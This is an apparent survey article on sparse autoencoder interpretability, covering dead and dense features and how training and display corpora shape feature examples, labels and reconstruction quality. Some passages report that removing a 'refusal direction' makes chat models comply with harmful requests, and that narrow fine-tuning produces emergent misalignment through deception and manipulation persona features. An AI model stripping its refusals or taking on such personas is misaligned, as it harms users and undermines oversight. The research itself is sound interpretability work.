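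The share of dead features also depends on the model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers language, vision, protein and genomic models, and reports shares from under 5 percent to over 95 percent. High shares coincided with unusually large values at a few positions in the activation vector. For every language model in the study, though, the researchers could train SAEs with no dead features.

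Changing the display corpus can't revive a feature that died in training, but a feature that is only silent on that corpus will fire once the researcher supplies the right text. The Gemma counts show that the second case can be common. At most 1 percent of the larger SAE's features can be dead on all text, because such features would be silent on both RedPajama-v2 and the Pile. So at least 14 of every 15 features that looked dead on RedPajama-v2 in short windows were alive.

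The number of dead features also depends on how researchers define "dead". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and researchers used the same limit when training the Llama 3.2 SAEs discussed below. A feature that fires on average once every 10 million tokens still has a 37 percent chance of counting as dead in any one stretch of that length. A feature that fires only on the BOS token will also look dead if the count leaves out special tokens.

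He et al. use a much shorter sample of 100,000 tokens. They consider about 10 percent inactive features satisfactory and accept a higher share for larger SAEs. Their 10 percent includes both extremely rare features and possible training failures, which are hard to tell apart with so few tokens. A feature that fires 200 times in 10 million tokens has a 14 percent chance of being inactive over 100,000 tokens if its firings are independent, and an 82 percent chance if they come in bursts of ten. The 10 percent limit is a rule of thumb for spotting problems during training. It doesn't show that the Gemma count, 15 percent inactive over 10 million tokens, is nearly normal, because a sample a hundred times larger should leave far fewer features inactive.

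A feature that never fires is easier to explain on artificial data than on real text. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that generates activations from known features, treats SAE features that never fire on its evaluation data as a sign of training problems. The rarest true features in its standard model have a base rate of 5 in 10,000, so a large enough sample should contain all of them many times. Real text has no known minimum rate. Some subjects may appear only once in a billion tokens, and an SAE with millions of features may have a feature for one of them.

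### What dense features are

He and colleagues also aim to keep the share of features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens below 2 percent. This is an easy target for their finished SAEs. Since the firing rates add up to L0, an SAE with an L0 of 50 must have fewer than 500 such features, and 500 is only 1.5 percent of their smaller dictionary of about 32,800. The limit is more demanding for older SAE designs, which had an L0 of about 150 in their comparison. That would allow up to 1,500 dense features, or 4.6 percent.

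Dense features have a poor reputation because their examples often have nothing obvious in common. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether these features are a side effect of training or reflect something in the language model. They defined a dense feature as one that fires on more than 10 percent of tokens and studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, mostly from the public Gemma Scope collection.

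Sun and colleagues used feature densities from more than one corpus. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, they used the values published on Neuronpedia. The site's page for one of these SAEs, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists a version of the Pile without copyrighted material as its dataset and about 4.1 million tokens for its sparsity statistics. Sun and colleagues also trained some SAEs on OpenWebText and measured those densities on 100 million tokens of C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. The choice of text is a much bigger source of uncertainty than chance, which hardly affects the rate of a dense feature in samples this large. A feature with a density of 10 percent would fire about 410,000 times in 4.1 million tokens.

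One experiment tested whether density is an accident of training. It identified the directions spanned by the dense features of an SAE from layer 25, removed them from the model's activation vectors, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features, while a control that removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features still had many dense ones. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't get rid of dense features, since their number levelled off early and then stayed stable.

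This is good evidence that dense features reflect something the model represents on most tokens. But the training text was OpenWebText and the densities were measured on C4, and both are mostly ordinary web pages. The test shows that the signal is present throughout that kind of text, but not whether the same features would be as dense on code or Korean.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. One feature fires when the activation vector points one way along a line, and its partner fires when the vector points the other way. If the vectors in a new corpus lie further towards one end of the line, one feature will fire more often and its partner less often, even though the model still represents the same signal. When a dense feature becomes rare, it is worth checking its partner before concluding that the signal has disappeared.

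### Which dense features should stay dense?

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six kinds. The last column below gives the expected effect of changing the corpus, inferred from what each kind tracks. The study didn't compare densities between corpora.

| Kind | What it tracks | Expected effect of a new corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence | small for distance from the start of the context if the windows are equally long; otherwise depends on the length of sentences and paragraphs |
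| Context-binding | whichever idea the text is currently about | density fairly stable in long prose, but very different examples |
| Nullspace | parts of the vector with little direct effect on the predicted token, some of which regulate the model's confidence | depends on how predictable the text is |
| Alphabet | the first letter of likely next tokens | depends on language and script |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | probably lower in text full of symbols, such as code |
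| Principal-component | the direction in which activation vectors vary most | hard to predict |

Position features are the most likely to have a stable density across corpora. To find them, the team ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through the model and checked whether the signal along each feature's direction rose or fell with distance from the start of the context, the last newline or the last full stop. Every context has a start, so features that track distance from it can respond in any corpus. Program code has few sentences in the usual sense, so features that track distance from the last full stop may have less to respond to there. The paragraph features seem to depend on more than formatting, because inserting extra newlines mid-paragraph didn't change their behaviour.

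Alphabet features, whose directions raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter, may easily drop below the 10 percent threshold for counting as dense. The team found 114 of them at layer 25. Only 21 were dense, and these made up about a fifth of all dense features at that layer. The dense examples they list have densities between 11 and 16 percent, with the feature for the letter U at 11 percent. A modest change in the mix of words could push that feature below the threshold even though its behaviour had barely changed.

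One study tested features on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of edited American English. In one pair, the first feature fired on words that carry much of the meaning, and the second fired on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". In a corpus with a different balance of these words, one feature should fire more often and the other less often.

Collecting examples for context-binding features takes the most care because these features fire on long runs of tokens about the current subject, which changes from text to text. In one passage, a pair of these features in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference.

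To test whether these features affect the model, the team pushed its activations towards one side of a pair while it continued a text. A second language model then judged whether the continuation resembled one feature's examples or the other's. For the 11 most responsive pairs, the judge found the answer unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

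The same problem affected labels. Given five passages from a single text, a labelling model described one of these features as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. When the passages came from different texts, its labels were vague, such as lists of related items. A corpus of a few long documents could therefore lead to a specific but misleading label, even though the feature may be equally dense in almost any long prose. If a dense feature's passages fit a specific label when they come from the same document but not when they come from different documents, context-binding is a likely explanation.

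The six kinds account for less than half of the dense features, and the cut-offs that define them are partly a matter of judgement. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. The density of such a mixture would be hard to predict on new text, because it would depend on how often each of those features occurs.

### Density measured in fifteen languages

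The clearest direct measurements come from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025), which calculated each feature's firing rate separately in 15 languages, using 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language. The SAEs covered all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B and had about two million features in total.

They kept features that, in at least one language, were active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples. They called a feature language-specific if its rate in every other language was less than half its highest rate. Of the 1,043 features they kept, 540 were language-specific and 503 were shared by two or more languages. The samples are small, but a feature active on 10 percent of tokens still fired at least 4,000 times, so chance can't explain differences this large.

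A language-specific feature can also be dense in other languages. One that fires on 50 percent of tokens in Thai could fire on 20 percent in English and still count as specific to Thai. But if a language-specific feature's highest rate in any language is below 20 percent, its rate in every other language must be below the usual threshold for density.

Some features are shared by many languages, and a few by all 15. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, while language-specific ones were mostly in the middle and late layers. This suggests that a feature that is dense in one language is more likely to be dense in others if it comes from the earlier part of the model. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same two cut-offs of 10 percent of tokens and 98 percent of examples, again applied to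 each language separately. Applying them to a pooled corpus would miss many of the features that these studies selected. If each of the 15 languages made up an equal share of the tokens, a feature that fired on 30 percent of tokens in one language and nowhere else would have an overall density of only 2 percent.

The language in which a feature fires most often may also differ from the language of its strongest examples. Andrylie and colleagues describe a layer 8 feature that their test assigned to Japanese but was strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. A label based on its firing rates would differ from one based on its top examples, so it makes sense to list both the rates and the examples by language.

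Firing rates may also vary between kinds of text in the same language. Two of the English-specific features in the last layer had labels about conversational fragments and about the structure of formal writing. If those labels are accurate, the features' densities should differ between chat transcripts and government reports. But the labels are based on the strongest examples, and both features were active in at least 98 percent of the English examples, so the difference may be smaller than the labels imply.

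*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses differences in feature activation to compare two datasets. For each feature, it computes the share of documents that activate the feature in one dataset and subtracts the share in the other. The features with the largest differences suggest properties that are more common in one dataset, and a language model then checks whether the datasets differ in those properties. Counting documents also reduces the effect of bursts, because a feature that fires fifty times in one article counts only once.

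Even an SAE with no dense features may have some on another corpus. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty on features that fire too often, and an aggressive version of it removed every feature with a firing rate above 10 percent on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data. Since no source can contribute more than the whole, a feature's rate on any one source can be as high as

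$$p_i(D_j) \le \frac{p_i(D)}{w_j}$$

If a language makes up 5 percent of the corpus, a feature with an overall rate of 4 percent could fire on as many as 80 percent of the tokens in that language. It would pass the test on the mixed corpus and still be one of the densest features on a dashboard built from that language alone.

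## What happens when features are displayed on text unlike the text the autoencoder was trained on?

Changing the display corpus changes the activation examples readers see for a feature, but not the feature. Retraining the autoencoder on a new corpus produces a different dictionary, which may have no counterpart to that feature.

### Two training corpora, two display corpora

With web text and chat transcripts as the two corpora, there are four combinations:

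| Training corpus | Displayed on web text | Displayed on chat transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Most features have examples. Concepts found mainly in chat may have no feature. | Features for rarer web topics have few examples or none. L0 is higher and reconstruction is poorer. Chat concepts appear as mixtures of broader features. |
| Chat transcripts | Features for chat concepts have few examples or none. L0 is higher and reconstruction is poorer. | Most features have examples. Concepts that are rare in chat may have no feature. |

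A missing feature is easy to confuse with a feature that has no examples. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for the end of a harmful request, but the display corpus consists of encyclopedia articles. The feature's dashboard will be empty until a researcher adds chat transcripts to the corpus. If the dictionary has no such feature, there will be no dashboard, and changing the display corpus won't help. To find the gap, a researcher has to run harmful requests through the model, list the features that fire, and check whether any of them is specific to such requests.

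A small example shows how the rise in L0 can happen. Suppose chat transcripts often produce the activation vector $(1, 1, 0.5)$ and web text almost never does. An SAE trained on chat can learn a feature in exactly this direction and reconstruct the vector with that feature alone. An SAE trained on web text may have only features with the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, which it learned for other purposes. Its best reconstruction is $(1, 1, 0)$, which takes two active features and still misses 11 percent of the vector's squared length. Chat passages then appear on the dashboards of both features, which readers may have labelled from web text alone.

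L0 can rise on a new corpus even as more features fall silent. The firing rates of all features add up to L0, so some features must fire more often when it rises, but others can stop firing because their subject is missing from the new corpus.

Some SAEs can't show this warning sign. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features active on each token. Their L0 therefore can't rise above that number on unfamiliar text, and the mismatch has to show up in the reconstruction error instead.

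### An early test with the Pile and chat transcripts

In 2024, researchers measured all four combinations on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on layer 13 of 24 for 400 million tokens, with the same training settings. The researchers put both corpora into the model's chat format, presenting each Pile passage as if a user had typed it, so the presence of chat formatting can't explain the differences between the two SAEs.

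The team then ran each SAE on both corpora. Besides L0, it measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. It also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and recorded how much the model's next-token prediction loss rose. The last column compares this rise with the rise from setting the activations to zero, where 100 percent would mean that the reconstructions didn't increase the loss.

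| Training corpus | Evaluated on | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 | 96.18% |
| The Pile | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 | 95.07% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 | 97.11% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The Pile | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 | 93.66% |

On each corpus, the SAE trained on the other corpus used more features and reconstructed the activations less accurately than the SAE trained on that corpus. On chat transcripts, the Pile SAE had about a third more active features per token than the chat SAE, but left 25 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 19 percent for the chat SAE.

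Comparing each SAE's L0 on the two corpora isolates the effect of the display corpus. The Pile SAE's L0 rose from 63 on the Pile to 75 on chat, so its average feature fired 19 percent more often. The chat SAE's L0 rose from 57 on chat to 71 on the Pile, an increase of 25 percent. Each SAE therefore had a higher L0 on the corpus it wasn't trained on. If the increases were only due to one corpus activating more features, both SAEs would have had a higher L0 on that corpus.

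Judging by the loss figures, the chat SAE seems to have reconstructed activations on the Pile less well than the Pile SAE did on chat. On the Pile, the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by about 24 percent with the Pile SAE's reconstructions and about 46 percent with the chat SAE's. On chat, it fell by 32 percent with the chat SAE's reconstructions and 39 percent with the Pile SAE's. This may be because the Pile contains many kinds of text, including code and scientific papers, some of which rarely appear in conversations.

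The percentages in the last column look reassuring mainly because they are measured against a very poor baseline. Setting the activations to zero raises the loss by about 10, so even doubling the loss added by the SAE lowers the score by only three or four points. Reporting only loss recovered could make a serious mismatch look minor.

Each figure is an average over 20 passages of 2,048 tokens (about 41,000 tokens in total), and only one SAE was trained on each corpus. The sizes of the gaps are therefore uncertain, but all the measures moved in the same direction on both corpora.

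### What the Pile SAE missed about refusals

Averages over all tokens don't show which concepts an SAE has missed, so the researchers also looked at one concept in detail. Chat models have a "refusal direction" in their activations, and removing it makes them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The researchers calculated this direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions by subtracting the average last-token activation vector for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones.

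Passing the vectors through an SAE first gives the SAE's version of the direction. The decoder bias appears in both averages and cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and each $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average activation on one set of instructions. The features with the largest weights contribute most to the SAE's separation of the two sets.

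The chat SAE's version was much closer to the true refusal direction and needed far fewer features. When the researchers kept only the features with the largest weights and refitted those weights, the Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to beat a single feature from the chat SAE.

They then read the top examples of the three highest-weighted features from each SAE, using the same 4 million or so tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M for all six. Because the display corpus was the same, the differences come from the dictionaries:

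| SAE | Weight | Where the feature was most active |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 0.92 | the same, often after requests with sexual content |
| Chat | −0.79 | formatting tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
| The Pile | 1.18 | formatting tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| The Pile | 0.99 | newlines and some formatting tokens, often in text about chemistry |
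| The Pile | −0.84 | formatting tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |

The Pile SAE had a feature for harmless instructions, but none of its top three features was specific to harmful ones. The two features with the largest weights seem to have other main uses, much as in the example with two directions. The team said it read the examples only shallowly, so its descriptions of individual features may be wrong.

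The Pile feature whose direction was closest to the refusal direction wasn't among these three. It fired on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the team interpreted it as a feature for harm in general. They suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to get their own feature among the SAE's 32,768, but that text about harm is common enough. A reader who searched the Pile SAE's dashboards for a refusal feature could easily choose this one, and its examples would seem to fit.

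An intervention distinguished the two concepts better than the examples did. The researchers gave the model 100 harmful instructions while removing one feature's direction from its activations at every layer and token. Removing the chat SAE feature closest to the refusal direction prevented more refusals than removing the closest Pile SAE feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

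Refusal is a concept from chat, so this test was likely to favour the SAE trained on chat. A concept from court rulings or source code might well have favoured the Pile SAE. The amount of training text doesn't explain the result, since an SAE trained only on the users' instructions (about 100 million tokens) also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did.

### What later work has added

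The interpretability company Goodfire had already reached a similar conclusion with a larger model. Its *Understanding and steering Llama 3* reports that, of the various combinations of training data tried on Llama 3 8B, LMSYS-Chat-1M gave the most effective features for chat applications.

The 2024 researchers suggested fine-tuning an existing SAE on the new kind of text instead of training another from scratch, and training on replies written by the model under study. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains replies from many chatbots, so its assistant turns aren't typical of any one model. McDougall and colleagues took both steps for Gemma Scope 2. They started from the SAEs for the base Gemma 3 models, had the chat models answer prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, another public conversation dataset, and fine-tuned the SAEs on the results.

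The evaluations of these SAEs mostly use text from the same distribution as the training data, so someone who runs one on different text shouldn't expect the reported L0 or reconstruction quality. JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active features, so L0 can rise on such text, as it did in the Qwen experiment.

Other developers haven't adopted the practice of training SAEs on chat data. The Qwen Team trained all of its SAEs on pretraining data, including those for Qwen3.5-27B, the only instruction-tuned model in *Qwen-Scope*. Training on pretraining data may work better with 80,000 features than it did with 32,768, because a larger dictionary has more room for rare concepts, but testing this would require a four-way comparison.

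Displaying a feature on a corpus unlike the training corpus can also show that the feature is broader than the training corpus could reveal. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, yet their Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on pictures of the bridge. Claude evidently represents the bridge similarly in text and pictures, so a feature learned from text carries over to pictures. An unfamiliar corpus is therefore worth displaying even when reconstruction is likely to be worse.

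*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* measures how much the dictionary itself depends on the training corpus by comparing SAEs with 12,288 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model. A feature counts as matched if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of at least one feature in the other SAE meets a fixed threshold.

| What differed between the two SAEs | Features matched |
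|---|---|
| Training corpus: TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |
| Training corpus: TinyStories or the Pile | 11% |
| Training corpus: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| Training corpus: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Training corpus: the Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Random seed only, both on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Random seed only, both on TinyStories | 56% |

TinyStories consists of simple synthetic stories, so its low figures are expected. But even dictionaries trained on the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections, shared fewer than a third of their features. Nearly half the features fail to match between seeds even when the text is identical, which provides a baseline for interpreting the other figures.

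All of these percentages depend on the threshold and the dictionary size. With only 3,072 features, the match between seeds rose to 83 percent on OpenWebText and 71 percent on TinyStories. The percentages may also be too high, because the method can match several features to the same counterpart. An unmatched feature doesn't prove that the other SAE lacks the concept, because the concept may be split across several of its features. But the results are a good reason not to carry a label over from one SAE to another just because both were trained on the same layer of the same model.

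### Do similar label scores mean that labels transfer?

One result suggests that the choice of display corpus may hardly matter. Paulo and colleagues labelled features of the 131,000-feature Gemma 2 9B SAE using passages from RedPajama-v2 and then from the Pile. The median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama-v2 (interquartile range 0.63 to 0.85) and 0.76 with the Pile (0.67 to 0.85). Another test, which checks whether a label's text embedding is closer to activating passages than to others, gave medians of 0.67 with RedPajama-v2 and 0.69 with the Pile.

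These tests used a little over 500 features, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The scores show that a labelling model can write labels of about equal quality from either collection, but not that it writes the same labels or that a label from one collection would work on the other.

For that, labels from each corpus would need scores on passages from both. Paulo and colleagues describe no such test, and their pipeline writes and scores each label on the same corpus. The scores below, for the made-up bracket feature, are also invented, but they show what this can hide:

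| Label | Scored on news | Scored on code |
|---|---|---|
| From news: "the end of a short aside or abbreviation" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| From code: "the end of a function call or condition" | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Scoring each label only on its own corpus would give 0.9 both times and suggest that the corpus made no difference, even though both labels would fail on the other kind of text. RedPajama-v2 and the Pile overlap much more than news and code do, so the real labels probably transfer better than the labels in this example, but scores from each label's own corpus can't show how much better.

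Rarely firing features are the other problem, because each feature needed 40 activating passages for its label and 100 for its scores. A feature that fires 200 times in bursts of ten appears in only about 20 passages, too few for either. Such features presumably dropped out of the comparison, and Paulo and colleagues limit their conclusion to active features. More would have dropped out on RedPajama-v2, where 30 percent of features fired rarely or never, than on the Pile, where 15 percent did.

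If all the rarely firing features dropped out, and each counted as a failure because it has no usable label, the gap between the median scores on RedPajama-v2 and the Pile would grow from 0.02 to roughly 0.08. Failures would make up the bottom 30 percent of all features on RedPajama-v2, so the overall median would fall at about the 29th percentile of the scored features. On the Pile, it would fall at about the 41st. Interpolating between the published quartiles and medians gives overall medians of roughly 0.65 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.73 on the Pile.

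The calculation ranks every rare feature below every scored one, which is too harsh because a feature with only 20 clear examples can still get a good label. But someone who opens a random dashboard wants to know how likely it is to have a usable label, and the original medians don't measure that. They measure only how well labels predict more passages from the same source, for features with plenty of examples.

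### The corpora behind the major public releases

The table below lists the training and display corpora of six public releases. Most of the display-corpus entries come from individual Neuronpedia dashboards, and other SAEs in the same release may use different settings. Each token count is the number of prompts multiplied by their length.

| Release and model | Training corpus | Display corpus |
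|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | a text-only dataset | the same dataset, according to Templeton and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B base | the Pile, as listed by Neuronpedia, but see below | the Pile, 3.1 million tokens |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B chat | the Pile, as listed by Neuronpedia, but see below | the Pile, 3.1 million tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 27B base | text like Gemma 3's pretraining data | the Pile, 101 million tokens, on Neuronpedia |
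| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 27B chat | the same, then Gemma's replies to LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant prompts | "lmsys + oasst1", 122 million tokens, on Neuronpedia |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B base | SlimPajama | SlimPajama, 3.1 million tokens, on Neuronpedia |
| Qwen-Scope, seven Qwen models | Qwen's pretraining data | not listed on Neuronpedia's release page |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B chat | not stated outright, probably LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1.3 million tokens, on Neuronpedia |

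The training corpus for the first Gemma Scope is uncertain. Neuronpedia lists the Pile as the dataset for these SAEs, but Paulo and colleagues call it only a closer proxy for the training data. If they are right, the text on the base model's dashboards differs mildly from the training text, and the dashboards' configuration panel doesn't show this. The chat model's dashboards also draw their examples from the Pile, which is a further limitation.

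The Qwen Team used about half a billion tokens of pretraining data, according to Alibaba Cloud. That corpus is private, as is Gemma 3's, so outsiders can't build a display corpus that matches either exactly. Readers can browse the features on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page, but the page doesn't list the source of the example text.

Goodfire doesn't name the training corpus for its two SAEs in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. We infer that it was LMSYS-Chat-1M because Goodfire presents the SAEs as building on its earlier work with that dataset. The display sample for the 70B model is the smallest in the table, at 1.3 million tokens. A feature that never fires in that sample could still have a firing rate of about 2 in a million.

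A smaller question is whether the dashboards for the Gemma 3 chat model, whose entry is "lmsys + oasst1", use those datasets as published. McDougall and colleagues trained on Gemma's own replies, while the published datasets contain replies from other chatbots and, in OpenAssistant's case, from people. If the dashboards use the published replies, the users' prompts match the training text but the replies don't. Features that respond to Gemma's particular way of answering would then have weaker examples than they should.

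In the Gemma Scope 2 dashboards, a base model's feature and its chat-model version can also look different because their examples come from different text. The base feature's examples come from the Pile and the chat feature's from conversations, even though the chat SAEs started as copies of the base ones and McDougall and colleagues designed them to be comparable. If the base dashboard shows encyclopedia articles about poisons and the chat dashboard shows people asking how to make them, the feature may have changed during fine-tuning, or it may have responded to both all along. Running both models and their SAEs on the same passages from both corpora would separate the two explanations.

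## What do chat transcripts, code and other languages show that English web text does not?

The Gemma 3 dashboards show that the model and the text can be chosen separately and that either can change a feature's examples. When the text is switched to code or another language, the model usually stays the same, so a difference in the examples is easier to trace to the text.

### Chat transcripts and the models that read them

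Chat transcripts contain requests to an assistant and its replies, which are rare on ordinary web pages. The transcripts therefore provide more examples for features that represent harmful requests, refusals and an assistant's usual phrases.

An SAE trained on a base model can usually reconstruct a chat model's activations on chat transcripts. He et al. ran 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model on which they had trained their SAEs. They tested 64 SAEs, two for each of the model's 32 layers. Except at the last layer, neither L0 nor the loss added by the reconstructions got noticeably worse. Reconstructions from one SAE at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model but only 0.090 in the chat model, with the same L0.

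He and colleagues think the rise is smaller because predicting the chat text is less sensitive to reconstruction errors, so it doesn't mean that the SAE suits the chat model better. The test also changed the model and the text together, so it can't separate their effects. An unchanged L0 shows only that the same number of features fired. They could be different features, or the same features with labels that no longer fit.

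In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) changed the text and the model one at a time. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on SlimPajama, at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

| Model | Text | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base | SlimPajama | starting point |
| Base | LMSYS-Chat-1M | about 5% higher |
| Chat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | another 2–3% higher |

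Changing the text made about twice as much difference as changing the model. Neither change mattered much for Qwen2.5, probably because its pretraining data already contained many conversations.

Good reconstruction can hide a change in which features fire. The team gave each base model and its chat version identical SlimPajama text, then kept the tokens where the two activation vectors differed most. These made up 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. For each one, the team divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The results ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 features per token, so if $s$ of them are the same in both models, the overlap is

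$$\frac{s}{200 - s}$$

An overlap of 0.1 means that about 18 of the 100 features were the same, and 0.5 means about 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They think fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones.

These overlaps probably overstate how much a dashboard would change. The team chose the tokens because the two models differed on them, and the measure weights all active features equally. A small change in the activation vector can swap the 100th strongest feature for the 101st without changing the top examples a dashboard shows.

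The change was clearer for features that fired more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the base and chat models shared only 5 of their top 64 such features. Formatting may explain part of the difference, since the chat model received each instruction in its chat template and the base model received it as plain text followed by a newline.

Examples collected from a base model can therefore lead to the wrong label for a feature in its chat version. Suppose a feature fires on crime reports in the base model, and after fine-tuning it also fires at the end of harmful requests. The label "crime reporting" would not cover those requests. Adding chat transcripts to the display corpus might not help if the researcher still runs the base model on them. The feature may not fire on harmful requests until after fine-tuning, so the researcher has to run the chat model.

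The choice of text matters just as much for features linked to an assistant's character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studies models that behave badly in many situations after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. This fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. The researchers traced the features that caused the behaviour to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A reader who saw only the web documents might label such a feature "fictional villains", which is accurate for those documents but doesn't describe the feature's effect on an assistant.

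A feature's firing also depends on the model version. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a "toxic persona" feature became more active as the share of incorrect data in the fine-tuning mixture rose, and the increase was already visible at 5 percent. Reports of its firing rate should therefore name the exact model as well as the corpus.

### Text people wrote and text the model generated

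ChatGPT wrote the replies in WildChat, so the Llama test ran the model on another assistant's answers. The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M also don't come from the model under study.

Chat transcripts can produce misleading examples when the replies come from a different model than the one being studied. Suppose ChatGPT answered a borderline request that Llama would have refused. A refusal feature in Llama might fire at the end of the request, but the passage on the dashboard would continue with a helpful answer, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the feature has nothing to do with refusal. If Llama had written the reply, the refusal would appear right after the activation.

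A model's own replies consist of tokens to which it assigned high probability, whereas text from people or other models contains more tokens with low probability under the model. Features that track uncertainty or an unexpected turn may therefore have fewer strong examples in the model's own replies. Those replies are better for learning what a feature does when the model answers users, but they show less of what the feature responds to when the model reads other text.

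*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Gemma Scope SAEs before and after further training on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and tests them separately on the model's own replies. The further training reduced the added loss on those replies, but too little to matter. It improved the reconstruction of the refusal direction more clearly, raising its cosine similarity to the original from 0.86 to 0.98.

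Chat corpora are also biased toward repeated text. Assistants often open with the same acknowledgement and close with the same offer of help, so a few stock phrases can supply many of a feature's strongest activation examples. A feature for politeness could then look like a feature for one sentence. The template tokens that mark each turn can also crowd out more varied examples.

### Repeated text in code

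This problem is worse in code, because programmers copy long passages exactly. Many source files start with the same licence header. If each context window begins at the start of a file, the header's tokens and the text before them are identical across these files, so every copy of the header produces the same activation values.

Suppose a feature's highest activation in a header is $v$, the header appears in $n$ files, and $m$ other passages have a higher peak than $v$. If there are no other ties, the number of copies in a top-$k$ list is

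$$\min(n,\; k - m)$$

as long as $m$ is smaller than $k$. With 400 copies and three stronger passages, the header fills 17 of the top 20 places. Those 17 examples contain no more information than one.

The resulting label can be wrong. A licence header is written in legal English, so a feature for disclaimers of liability may fire on it. A reader who sees 17 headers from source files might label the feature "the start of a program", although it would also fire on the small print of an insurance contract. Sampling from the whole activation range only partly solves this problem. If the header accounts for 400 of the feature's 1,000 active windows, it will still make up about 40 percent of a random sample.

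Indentation causes problems mainly by changing token counts. Some tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, give each space its own token, while others combine a run of spaces into one. With the first kind, changing a file's indentation from four spaces to eight adds tokens without adding any code. A feature for variable names would then fire on a smaller share of the tokens, and a feature for indentation would fire on a larger share.

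Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, encountered formatting features when they looked for features that predict whether code is correct. They gave Gemma 2 2B a set of 1,000 short Python problems, ran tests on its solutions, and compared Gemma Scope features at the last token of each prompt. They had first removed features that are common in general text, defined as those active on more than 2 percent of a sample of the Pile. A feature for everyday Python formatting could pass this filter and still be active on much of the Python text.

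The feature that best predicted correct code seemed to respond to formatting, and often classified tidy but wrong solutions as correct. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.504, compared with 0.821 for the feature that best predicted wrong code. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model detects errors but has no comparable signal for correctness.

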